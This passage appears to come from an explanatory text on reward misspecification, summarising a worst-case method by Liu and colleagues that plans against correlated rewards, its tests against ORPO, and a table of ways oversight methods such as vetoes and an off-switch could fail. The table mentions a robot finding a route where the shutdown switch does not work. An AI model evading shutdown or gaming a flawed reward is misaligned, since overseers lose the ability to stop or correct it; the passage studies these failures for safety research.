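Suppose a robot has been using three routes equally often, and the learned reward scores them 1.22, 0 and −1.22 after rescaling. If the correlation $r$ between the learned and true scores is 0.4, the true scores could be −0.16, 1.30 and −1.14. A robot that always took the first route would then do worse than before. Under the formula, the robot takes the first route two times in three and the second one time in three, which guarantees an improvement of 0.33 standard deviations. Taking the first route every time is best only when $r$ is above about 0.87.

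Liu and colleagues prove that the true improvement is at least the value of this formula if $r$ is right and the new policy never does anything the reference policy never did. They also offer a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This version outputs the weights that would hurt the policy most, which an engineer can use to find weaknesses in the reward.

Both versions were compared with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The tests covered simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering grid and a language model. The new policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and were competitive on the true reward. The version with known features lost its advantage when the true reward included features it hadn't seen in training.

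A method trained to maximise worst-case scores would be expected to improve them. A somewhat stronger test used 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations, in the traffic and pandemic simulations. Over a wide range of correlations, the general version had the highest average return and the least variation. But every reward in this test also satisfied the method's assumption.

Engineers can't measure $r$ without knowing the true reward, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Their algorithm must also estimate how often each policy visits each situation. Poor estimates let some ORPO policies enter situations the reference policy had never visited, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Training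 the estimator for longer reduced this problem. The researchers excluded trajectories that entered such situations from their scores and separately reported how common those trajectories were.

### What each method must get right

All these methods replace the assumption that the reward is correct with other assumptions. The table gives one way each method could still fail with the cup.

| Method | What must be right | How it could fail |
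|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The designer's test conditions, and sensors to which new things look new | The camera labels the laptop a place mat |
| Worst-case planning | A range that includes the true reward, and a sensible reference | The range stops at $w$ = 1, so the short route looks better even at worst |
| Waiting for a veto | The robot's beliefs about the plan's value, and a person who can judge it | The owner approves the route from another room without seeing the laptop |
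| Testing the model on orders | A shared understanding of what each action is | The robot's "long route" includes a path that crosses the laptop |
| Hard-coded switch | A working switch, and no benefit to the robot from avoiding it | The robot finds a quicker route where the switch doesn't work |
| Planning against correlated rewards | The correlation, and a reference policy that covers what the robot will do | The engineer assumes $r$ = 0.9 when it is 0.4 |

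*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a robot in an assistance game never keeps running when a vigilant person would stop it. These conditions include the robot knowing everything the person sees and the person never asking for an unnecessary shutdown. The first condition fails when an owner notices a loose cable that the robot's camera can't see.

Only the hard-coded switch works without any model of what the owner wants, but somebody has to notice the problem in time to press it. The short route takes four seconds. To avoid an accident this fast, the robot needs to be cautious before it sets off. The switch is more useful for stopping it from repeating the mistake every morning.
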